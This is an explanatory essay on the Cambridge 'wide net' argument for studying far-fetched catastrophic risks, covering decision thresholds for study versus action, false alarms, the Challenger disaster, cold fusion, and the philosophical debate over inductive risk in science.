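# The Case for a Wide Net in Catastrophic-Risk Research: False Negatives, False Positives and Far-Fetched Dangers

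## What is the case for a wide net?

The case for a wide net is that researchers looking for extreme technological risks, meaning dangers created by technology that could kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation, should give many improbable scenarios a first look. Its supporters expect most of these scenarios to come to nothing, but they argue that wrongly dismissing one real danger would be far worse than studying a number of unreal ones. The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge put the argument in these terms in the 2010s. It draws on decision theory, which deals with choice under uncertainty, and on a debate in the philosophy of science about how much evidence a scientist should demand when a mistake would hurt people.

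The underlying problem is a lack of records. Insurers can price car cover because cars crash every day, and even for natural catastrophes the past provides some evidence of the risk. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) used the age of the human species to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2000, a little under 2%. So the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500 per century, provided that conditions have not changed much.

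A new technology's track record is too short to give a useful estimate of its risk. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and the fact that they haven't ended civilisation in that time rules out very little. Even if they had a 50% chance of doing so in any given century, civilisation would more likely than not survive the first eighty years. Technologies that don't exist yet have no record. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the general point in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats* that such catastrophes are so rare or so new that researchers have little data and little chance to learn from past events.

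Huw Price, a philosopher and one of CSER's founders, said in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that judging the danger from synthetic biology or artificial intelligence (AI) over a century also requires predicting how powerful those technologies will become. His rough guess at the danger from each ranged from zero to 10%, though he said he was no expert. Anyone who raises such a danger early has to speculate and has little evidence to show sceptical colleagues.

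### How the argument arose

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that he knew of the idea but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with such a practical background. He was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who had warned for years about the misuse of biotechnology. Price brought Tallinn and Rees together.

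The plan for a research centre came out of the founders' conversations in the spring of 2012. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the topics they had in mind as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered because serious dangers might be going without attention due to their poor reputation. From then on, the founders meant to use the standing of Cambridge and of their better-known supporters to move neglected topics away from the fringe. They wanted to give these topics enough respectability to find out which dangers needed work and which could safely go back to the sidelines.

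A far-fetched scenario here means a possible danger that most informed people judge too improbable to study when they first hear of it. Even people who agreed that technology might end civilisation disagreed about which scenarios fitted that description. Price mentions a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria and found the danger from AI "comparatively far-fetched", though he admitted he had no expertise in it. Price had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism. This disagreement may be a reason for a wide net, since a search guided by any one person's hunches would miss what worried the others, but it could also mean that the hunches carry little information.

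In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a CSER project on managing extreme technological risk, and one of its five parts dealt with the culture of science. The wide-net argument takes its name from the project's application, which Price reprints. The applicants wrote that predicting extreme risks would probably mean evaluating some seemingly far-fetched possibilities long in advance. They expected many of these to prove negligible, but argued that "the net needs to be cast widely in the first instance" to improve the odds of catching the risks that matter, and of catching them early.

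The applicants then complained that science is bad at this. They cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who had described strong pressure on scientists to work within the theories that dominate their field. They conceded that later work has failed to vindicate far more fringe proposals than it has vindicated, and that the ordinary process of science does eventually sort the good from the bad. But they objected to how long this takes. If a correct theory of stomach ulcers takes twenty years to win acceptance, the delay does harm, but doctors can still use the theory afterwards. A correct warning about a civilisation-ending technology may be worthless if it is accepted even a year too late.

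In April 2017 CSER and When Experts Disagree, a University College Dublin project, held a workshop on the subject at Trinity College, Cambridge. The organisers invited philosophers of science and several speakers whom they called their mavericks, researchers who felt that their work had damaged their reputations. The mavericks had worked on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate or another planet-wide system) and cold fusion, a disputed claim about nuclear reactions near room temperature. Cold fusion became Price's main example of a "reputation trap", a subject so discredited that anyone who examines it loses standing. Heather Douglas, one of the philosophers, argued in CSER's lecture that month, *Responsibility and Inequality in a Risky World* (2017), that experts can share responsibility for the risks of the knowledge they produce but can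 never hand all of it to others.

In CSER's announcement, *Risk & the Culture of Science*, the organisers said they hoped to design a "maverick room", a protected space for unconventional researchers, and described the workshop as a first step. They left open how such a room would work and whether anyone could build one.

### The argument in six claims

Stated in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions. After each claim comes the condition under which it would fail.

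1. New technological dangers come with little data. *False if theory, small trials or comparable technologies allow good estimates.*
2. Some real dangers will look far-fetched while there is still time to act. *False if informed people come to recognise every real danger in time anyway.*
3. Wrongly dismissing a real danger costs far more than studying an unreal one. *False if study is itself hazardous or displaces more valuable work, or if an early warning would change nothing.*
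4. So the bar for study should be low. *False if more scenarios clear a low bar than anyone could examine.*
5. Scientific culture sets the bar high. *False if scientists already give unconventional warnings a fair hearing.*
6. So institutions should make room for unconventional warnings. *False if the extra room brings in noise and no additional real dangers.*

The Cambridge founders did not number these claims themselves, and they argued for some much more than for others. Their funding application stressed how much could be lost by missing a real danger, but did not estimate what would be lost by pursuing an imaginary one. Price came closer to comparing the two in a 2015 essay on cold fusion, where he said a wrong lead would waste some time and money. But he was writing about a possible source of clean energy, where a miss means forgoing a benefit. He said only that he suspected the same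 balance of losses applied to some extreme risks.

The third claim depends heavily on the size of the stakes. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to assess risks of this kind, argues that if a hazard threatens a great many lives, examining it in some detail is a moral duty as well as a rational choice. But attention is scarce. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that researchers who studied the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, complained that speculation about human-level AI was premature and drew attention away from the social effects of the specialised systems already in use. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply that one kind of risk research need not come at the expense of another. This is plausible where a new subject attracts new money, as it did at CSER, but less so where two subjects compete for the same few specialists.

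The second claim concerns timing. The founders' case depends on there being real dangers that keep looking silly until there is little time left to prevent them. If every real danger became plausible to most experts a decade before the last chance to prevent it, ordinary science would be enough. One reason to expect some dangers of this kind is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good-story bias", an idea that *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) applies to the history of the field. Novels and films have shaped how people imagine the end of the world, and writers choose catastrophes that make good stories, so a dull route to disaster can seem far-fetched merely because nobody has dramatised it. If Bostrom is right, a first impression of absurdity is weak evidence that a scenario is impossible, but we can't infer from this how many absurd-sounding scenarios are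 real.

The workshop's participants could support the claim about scientific culture with testimony and a mechanism. *Trust in Science* (Baghramian, 2017) describes the mechanism as a dilemma: science cannot work without trust, but the need to appear trustworthy makes scientists avoid risk, and the peer-review panels that award grants make this worse. A researcher who wants funding therefore has a motive to avoid studying hazards that sound odd. Baghramian leaves open how strong the effect is and whether it suppresses warnings of danger in particular.

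Even if all four premises hold, the last claim also requires that a deliberate effort to shelter mavericks would reveal real dangers that scientists would otherwise miss. In 2017 this was a hope that the organisers had put to their guests as a question.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false negative means dismissing a real danger, and a false positive means accepting a nonexistent danger as real. False positives include two very different mistakes. A fruitless inquiry is the study of a danger that turns out not to exist, without any action against it. A false alarm is a public warning or costly measure against a danger that does not exist.

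| | The danger is real | The danger does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **People dismiss it** | False negative: nobody prepares | Correct dismissal |
| **People take it seriously** | Correct warning: there may be time to prevent it | False positive: a fruitless inquiry if they only study it, a false alarm if they warn the public or impose measures |

"Real" in this table means that the technology could bring about the catastrophe, whether or not it ever does. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, a remark that Beckstead and Ord cite. No war followed, but it would be odd to conclude that those who feared one had raised a false alarm. False positives are therefore hard to count. When a catastrophe doesn't happen, the danger may have been imaginary, people may have averted it, or they may have been lucky.

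Someone can dismiss a real danger on the best evidence of the day, so calling a false negative an error does not imply blame.

Claire Craig, whose paper on risk communication Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote, observed that politicians worry about having failed to act when they should have, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that is not robust. The scientists' worry makes sense when they publish. The founders object that researchers let the same worry govern the earlier decision whether to investigate at all, when the worst that can follow is usually a fruitless inquiry.

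### Three decisions

Taking a danger seriously involves at least three decisions: whether to give a scenario a first look, whether to fund sustained study of it, and whether to act against it. Much of the confusion about the argument comes from treating these as one decision.

Geoengineering shows how much a first look, sustained study and action differ in what they require. One proposal is to pump sulphate particles into the high atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, raise the possibility that suddenly halting such a programme would bring catastrophic warming. In a first look, a few researchers might spend some weeks checking whether the mechanism makes physical sense and how bad the result could be. Sustained study would take years of climate modelling and a substantial budget. Action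 might mean a treaty that forbids the technology.

If the danger is imaginary, the first two decisions waste time and money, but the last, a treaty, would take away a possible defence against global warming. A false alarm and a missed danger could then both be disastrous, so the lopsided comparison in the third claim no longer holds. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that once the technology is available, doing nothing is also a decision.

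The original argument concerns only a first look at scenarios and sustained study of them. The applicants wanted a wide net "in the first instance" so that they could sort the scenarios, most of which they expected to discard. Beckstead and Ord keep to similar limits when they discuss AI. They describe a 2009 meeting of about twenty leading AI researchers, where a panel was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale but gave no reasons. They contrast this with a 2012 survey of the hundred most-cited researchers in the field, in which the typical respondent gave an 8% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. Only 29 people replied, and Beckstead and Ord warn against taking the numbers at face value. They argue from this conflict for deeper investigation and for including the issue in the government's horizon-scanning, its routine search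 for emerging problems. For measures against existential risks in general, they add the condition that the danger should have "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility".

The sceptical panel also treated the decisions separately. Its members thought the radical outcomes were unlikely and wanted to tell the public so, but they agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable.

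Supporters of the argument have not always separated study from action. Tallinn liked to compare work on catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt, which is sensible even when a crash is improbable. But a seat belt is a precaution that costs almost nothing, so the comparison treats study and action alike and ignores how expensive action can be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) is named for the rule that a larger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. It refers to the bar for "taking a risk seriously", which could mean any of the three decisions. Two separate thresholds would be clearer. The threshold for study is the lowest probability at which investigating a danger is worth the cost, and the threshold for action is the lowest probability at which costly measures are worth taking. A scenario can be probable enough to study but far too improbable to justify such measures.

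## How improbable must a danger be before it can be ignored?

How improbable a danger must be before it can be ignored depends on what a response would cost and how much it would save, and a response can be anything from a cheap study to a treaty. Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. He wanted it to be as memorable as "correlation is not causation", so that scientists and journalists would have no excuse for forgetting it. His paper was a 2023 preprint that appeared in a journal the following year. Its immediate target was a *Nature* editorial that dismissed existential risk from AI, but he regards the rule as ordinary safety practice.

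Governments often fail to follow this slogan. According to *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, frequent hazards justify spending on protection, while rare ones tend to get lower priority, leaving communities unprepared. The slogan sets no threshold for ignoring a danger, so we need a short calculation to find one.

### Where the bar comes from

Suppose that a danger is real with probability p, and that people can either respond to it or dismiss it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means responding to a danger that doesn't exist, and let C_FN be the cost of a false negative. If people respond, the loss they should expect from error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they dismiss the danger, it is p × C_FN. So responding is the better choice when

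p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. When the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, and people should respond only to dangers that are more likely than not. When a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless response, the threshold drops to 1%. Anyone who follows the rule will therefore sometimes act as if something improbable were true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the customer is probably honest.

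The cost of a false positive (C_FP) and the cost of a false negative (C_FN) are each the extra loss from making the wrong choice instead of the right one in the same circumstances. Elkan warns that people often measure the two from different starting points. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a $50 billion response would halve the loss. If the danger is unreal, responding wastes $50 billion, so this is C_FP. If the danger is real, dismissing it costs $1 trillion, while responding costs $550 billion (the response plus the remaining half of the loss). C_FN is the difference, $450 billion. The threshold for action is then 50 / (50 + 450), or 10%. Someone who took C_FN to be the full $1 trillion would put the threshold just under 5%, and would pay for responses that cost more than they can be expected to save.

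The $1 trillion also has to be the expected loss if the danger is real, because a real danger may never strike. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of striking and causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss would be $100 billion. The response would then cost $50 billion and save $50 billion, so it would break even only if the danger were certain to be real.

Price's slogan leaves out how much the bar depends on the response. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and $50 billion could still halve the loss, the threshold for action falls from 10% to 1%. But if halving a loss ten times as large takes a response ten times as expensive, it stays at 10%. And if nothing anyone could do would reduce the loss, no probability is high enough to justify spending the money. A big bang lowers the bar only when there is something affordable to do about it. (If the possible loss has no upper limit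 the bar sinks towards zero, which is a problem for the whole approach.)

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis above which doctors should treat. Calculations from expected harms and benefits put this threshold at around 2% to 3% for patients whose sputum shows no bacteria under the microscope. But most physicians say they would not treat anyone whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing harm by treating a healthy patient more than allowing harm by leaving a sick one untreated. In a Rwandan study, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once the researchers included cost and regret.

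This may be a bias, or it may be a reasonable moral view about the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The formula can't be used to settle which, because people choose the costs that go into it. In the invented example, doubling the cost assigned to a needless response would raise the threshold for action from 10% to about 18%.

### A much lower bar for study

The decisions discussed so far have been between responding and doing nothing. In medicine, a doctor can usually also order a test, and *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to decide when to do so, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, should treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and should test only if it falls in between. The lower threshold corresponds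 to the probability at which a danger becomes worth studying.

Suppose researchers can investigate the invented catastrophe for $2 million. They will confirm the danger half the time if it is real, and never if it is not. Each confirmation leads to a response that saves $450 billion after its own cost. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected gain from the study is p × ½ × $450 billion, or p × $225 billion. This exceeds $2 million whenever p is above about 1 in 112,500, a threshold more than ten thousand times lower than the one for action.

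This is the calculation that supporters of a wide net would like to be able to make, but it assumes that the researchers never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that they wrongly confirm 1% of unreal dangers, and that the government launches the $50 billion response every time they confirm one. Each study of an unreal danger then leads to an average waste of $500 million, which is 250 times what the study itself costs. In billions of dollars, the study pays when

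225p > 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.002,

which means above about 1 in 450. The $2 million barely matters any more. Even if the researchers worked for nothing, the bar would stay at about 1 in 450, because what sets it is the cost of the false alarms.

Now suppose that the government waits for a second, independent study of the same quality, which it commissions only if the first one confirms the danger. The chance that both studies confirm a danger is one in four if the danger is real and 1 in 10,000 if it isn't. The average waste per unreal danger falls from $500 million to $5 million, and the probability needed to justify the first study drops to about 1 in 16,000. But if the second team borrows a mistaken model from the first, it will probably repeat the false alarm, and the probability needed will rise back towards 1 in 450.

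Real clinical thresholds for testing and treating show a similar but smaller gap. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis outside the brain. For unstable patients, the threshold was 3.4% for treatment and 0.08% for a rapid genetic test. For stable patients, who can wait more safely, it was about 80% for treatment and 8% for the test.

### Why a lower bar brings more false alarms

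The 50% and 1% in the invented study depend partly on how much evidence the researchers choose to demand before they call a danger real. Signal detection theory describes the tradeoff. If the researchers score every scenario by how strongly the evidence points to a real danger, real dangers will tend to score higher than unreal ones, but the two groups will overlap. Lowering the score that counts as confirmation therefore catches more of the real dangers but also confirms more of the unreal ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) made this point about medical tests that give a reading on a continuous scale, where the doctor's choice of cutoff determines how many sick patients the test misses and how many healthy ones it flags.

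The cutoff for ignoring a danger should depend on which mistake is worse. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, borrow two examples from Heather Douglas. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain so that it rarely sends home someone with a dangerous heart problem. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it rarely convicts an innocent one.

A warning system can be well designed even if nearly all its alarms are false, as long as missing a real danger is bad enough. In Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, an animal hears a noise that may be a lion. It loses 100 calories by fleeing and 10,000 by failing to flee from a real lion, so it should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, because a louder noise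 is more likely to be a lion, but the example shows that a long run of false alarms doesn't prove a warning system is too sensitive.

The animal can reduce both kinds of mistake only by getting better at telling the sound of a lion from other noises. Nesse explains that more information moves the two groups of signals further apart, so false alarms can fall without any loss of safety. Researchers can get that information from better studies.

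The choice matters most when real dangers are rare. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 far-fetched scenarios, each with the same costs as the invented catastrophe, and two of them are real. The table compares four ways of checking them. Each study costs $2 million, and the government responds to every danger that passes the check.

| Method of checking | Share of real dangers confirmed | Share of unreal dangers confirmed | Lowest probability at which checking pays | Confirmed among 2 real and 998 unreal |
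|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study | 50% | 1% | 1 in 450 | 1 real, 10 unreal |
| One study with a stricter cutoff | 30% | 0.1% | 1 in 2,600 | 0.6 real, 1 unreal |
| Two independent studies | 25% | 0.01% | 1 in 16,000 | 0.5 real, 0.1 unreal |
| One better study | 80% | 0.1% | 1 in 6,900 | 1.6 real, 1 unreal |

With one ordinary study per scenario, the government saves about $450 billion on the real danger it catches and wastes about $500 billion on the ten that don't exist. After paying $2 billion for the studies, it is about $51 billion worse off than if nobody had looked. With two rounds of study, it saves $225 billion on average and wastes $5 billion, which leaves it about $218 billion better off. But it also misses three-quarters of the real dangers, because the second round screens out real dangers as well as unreal ones. The better study catches more real dangers than the ordinary one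 and also raises fewer false alarms, which changing the cutoff could not do.

A stricter cutoff for improbable scenarios can also make more of them worth studying. In the table, it lowers the minimum probability worth studying from 1 in 450 to 1 in 2,600. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan finds the same problem in medicine. The standard threshold method treats a test's error rates as fixed, although the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test, so doctors who use the method test too little.

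### What a finding is worth

The ordinary study does so badly in the table because the government reacts to it foolishly. Before any study, each of the 1,000 scenarios has a 1-in-500 chance of being real. After one confirmation the chance is about 9%, since the researchers confirm about ten unreal dangers for every real one. This is still below the 10% threshold for action, so a government that understood the numbers would not spend $50 billion at this point.

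But if one confirmation isn't enough to justify a response, and the government will seek no further evidence, the study can't change what anybody does and the $2 million is wasted. Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before making a decision the value of information. It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision. In an example from the US National Academies, an abnormal exercise test puts the probability of heart disease at 98% and a normal one puts it at 76%. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability has no reason to order the test.

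If a second study also confirms the danger, the probability rises from about 9% to about 83%, far above the threshold for action. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5% and the government can hold back. So once a first study has confirmed a danger, a second is worth about $20 billion, although it costs only $2 million. Most of the first study's value comes from identifying which scenarios to study again.

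Studying improbable dangers does little harm only if researchers check positive findings further before anyone acts on them. If politicians or the public treat every preliminary confirmation as a reason to act, researchers should study fewer scenarios. The wide-net argument usually compares the cost of research with the damage from a catastrophe, but the harm other people do by acting on the results may matter more than the cost of the research.

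There is also an upper limit. If the chance that the danger is real is already above about 18%, even a negative result from one ordinary study would leave it above 10%, so the government should respond without waiting unless a better study is available. Further research on a danger this probable can be a way of putting off the decision.

All this requires a value for p, which nobody can measure for new technologies. Price replies that decision-makers have always had to work with rough and disputed probabilities. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to such forecasts only as grounds for public policy, especially where the policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. It does not object to forecasting as an academic activity. Having separate thresholds for study and action helps here. Suppose experts can agree only that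 p lies between 1 in 10,000 and 5%. In the invented example, this whole range is above the 1-in-16,000 threshold for study and below the 10% threshold for action, so they can begin studying the danger without first agreeing how likely it is.

### The shuttle and the airliner

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected.

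In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the technology of the time.

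Price describes 1 in 100,000 as the level of risk that NASA's managers aimed for, but Feynman reports it as the level they claimed to have reached. If the managers had accepted the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and flown anyway, their mistake would have been to tolerate too much risk, but according to Feynman they got the probability wrong. Hot gas had eroded some of the seals on earlier flights, and officials took the shuttles' return as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. In one case officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all.

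Challenger still supports a low bar for action when the precautions do little harm. Waiting for warmer weather would have been a minor setback compared with losing a shuttle and seven lives, so even a modest chance of failure justified a delay. But Challenger is weaker evidence for a wide net, because the danger was never far-fetched. As Price acknowledges, the people who gave the warning were unusually well placed to judge it.

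Price wants a stricter standard than the shuttle's for dangers to the whole species, and he suggests using commercial aviation's. Feynman had made a similar comparison when he complained that NASA encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. Price estimates about one serious accident per 10 million flights, using a figure of about 100,000 commercial flights a day and assuming three serious accidents a year. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from AI that could threaten the species, and concludes that even an extremely small probability is enough to take the risk seriously.

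People take millions of flights a year, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to a single flight for a technology that could end civilisation. If a threshold of 1 in 10 million applied to each day of use, the risk would add up to about 1 in 270 over a century of daily use. If it applied to the whole century, it would be more than 36,000 times stricter. The accident rate also shows only how safe airlines have managed to be. Passengers might have accepted a somewhat higher risk, or might prefer to pay for a lower one.

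Even in the right units, the airline figure would be a level of acceptable risk, the chance of disaster that people will live with in return for a technology's benefits. It can't settle whether a danger is worth studying, because that depends on the cost of a study, its reliability and what people would do with the result. With the $2 million study that never raises a false alarm, a danger with a probability of 1 in 10 million would be worth investigating if a confirmed warning would save more than $40 trillion, which is plausible for a danger to the whole species. But if researchers wrongly confirm 1% of unreal dangers, and each confirmation sets off a $50 billion response, a confirmed warning would have to save about $10,000 trillion for the same danger to be worth studying.

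### Extraordinary claims

Price agrees with sceptics that people should be very cautious about surprising claims until they have a great deal of evidence, but he denies that this is a good reason to ignore the evidence or to assume that none exists. He makes this argument in his 2015 essay on cold fusion, reprinted in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. It bears on an objection a sceptic might raise, that taking far-fetched dangers seriously is unscientific. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the claim that a new technology could end civilisation is certainly extraordinary. Price accepts the maxim, but on his view it doesn't justify dismissing such a claim without looking at the evidence.

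The two principles are compatible because Sagan's maxim is about belief and Price's principle is about attention. One of the 1,000 invented scenarios, with its 1-in-500 chance of being real, illustrates both. A single confirmation is 50 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, but the danger is still probably unreal after one. As Sagan's maxim implies, belief requires more evidence, and it becomes reasonable only after two independent confirmations, which together are 2,500 times more likely if the danger is real. Yet the scenario was worth studying from the start, provided that the government would wait for the second result.

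Price also has an argument about the burden of proof. In 2016 a *New Scientist* editorial said that there was still no compelling reason to think cold fusion would work. Price compares this to someone on a ship's bridge arguing that there is no compelling reason to think there are icebergs at this latitude. For safety, he says, the crew needs a compelling reason to be confident that there aren't any. This is a good argument for posting a lookout, but a much weaker one for an expensive response. In the invented example, someone who wants the government to spend $50 billion still has to show that the danger is at least 10% likely.

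In a later essay in the same paper, Price suggested that a 5% chance that cold fusion is real should be enough to earn it serious attention. His critics thought the probability was much lower, and the argument returned to how likely cold fusion was. Both sides might have made more progress by asking what a first look would cost and what anyone would do with the result, since a cheap study with careful follow-up can be worth doing at probabilities hundreds of times lower than 5%.

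Both principles are open to abuse. A funder who demands extraordinary evidence before paying for any research may prevent anyone from collecting it. Someone raising an alarm may treat the size of the catastrophe as a reason to believe in it. Higher stakes can justify investigating a less likely danger, but they don't make it more likely.

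## Should the stakes affect what scientists accept?

Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether the stakes should affect how much evidence scientists demand before they accept that a danger is real or that a technology is safe. They call the problem inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Price and his co-authors draw on this debate when they defend a low bar for disasters, so it matters whether the case for a wide net depends on how the debate is settled.

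### How strong is strong enough?

The classic statement of the argument is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Others had already pointed out that scientists make value judgments when they choose which problems to work on. Their opponents replied that this choice comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment inside the work itself.

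1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People should demand much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill someone. Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level, the rate of false positives they will tolerate when there is no real effect. The usual level is 5%, but he quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary figures.

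His argument is about what accepting a hypothesis involves. He left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether scientists notice themselves making such judgments. But he did wonder how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

### Reporting probabilities instead

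Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. He thought scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus but is 99% likely to be safe. A vet might reasonably want 95% before inoculating pet monkeys, while a doctor might want 99.99% before inoculating children. If the scientist accepts that the vaccine is safe, the doctor gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet loses a usable vaccine. Applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong answer for less dangerous uses. If the scientist instead reports the 99% probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold. Choosing a single standard is even harder for a general scientific law, which people may use in thousands of decisions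 where errors have different consequences.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who settles on a probability of 99%, he said, is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. That hypothesis could be mistaken too, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any other hypotheses. He counted the objection among the weightiest against his own view, and admitted that textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He thought these difficulties might refute his account, but that Rudner's would still be wrong.

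Jeffrey seems right about belief. Someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without having a further opinion on whether 70% is the correct figure. But publishing a figure is an action. A scientist who publishes 70% has decided not to spend another month checking it, and whether that was a good decision depends partly on what would happen if the figure were wrong. So Rudner's point still applies to published reports, although mistaking 68% for 70% will usually do less harm than declaring a dangerous vaccine safe. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, using a more general assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results.

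### Choices inside the research

Even a scientist who only reports probabilities has to produce the evidence behind them. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers take inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her example is research into whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Regulators relied heavily on a study that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. The toxicologists gave rats one of three doses for two years, kept a control group without dioxin, and then examined the animals' livers.

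Some rats develop cancer even without dioxin, so the researchers need a significance level to decide when the dosed animals have enough extra tumours to attribute them to the dioxin. If the level is too strict, regulation may be too weak to protect public health, and if it is too lax, industry may bear needless costs. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Douglas acknowledges that most researchers simply use whatever level is standard in their field or software. Even when they don't choose the level deliberately, it still determines the balance between the two errors.

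The tumours were hard to classify. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification meant to make the categories clearer, but still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Pathologists will understate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless and overstate it if they call every one cancerous.

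The usual safeguard is blinding, which means hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists. Any bias in their judgements should then affect dosed and undosed rats equally, leaving the difference between the groups about the same. But the two higher doses had caused liver damage that was visible on the slides, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. Most of the borderline growths came from these two groups.

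There was also a dispute about what the results meant. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours, which might mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. But each group contained only about 50 female rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, a group of 50 would have a 60% chance of showing no extra cases, while the same effect in a million people would mean 10,000 cancers. Evidence for a threshold came from the higher doses, where nearly all the rats with tumours also had damaged livers. If the damage caused the tumours, a dose too low to damage the liver might be safe. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times more dioxin in the environment than countries that did not, such as the United States.

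A toxicologist who reported only a final probability would already have made all these choices. Douglas concludes that researchers should weigh the consequences of error when making these choices, provided that the consequences are foreseeable and the uncertainty is substantial. She exempts some research, such as work on the properties of atom beams, where it is hard to see how a mistake could hurt anyone outside the field.

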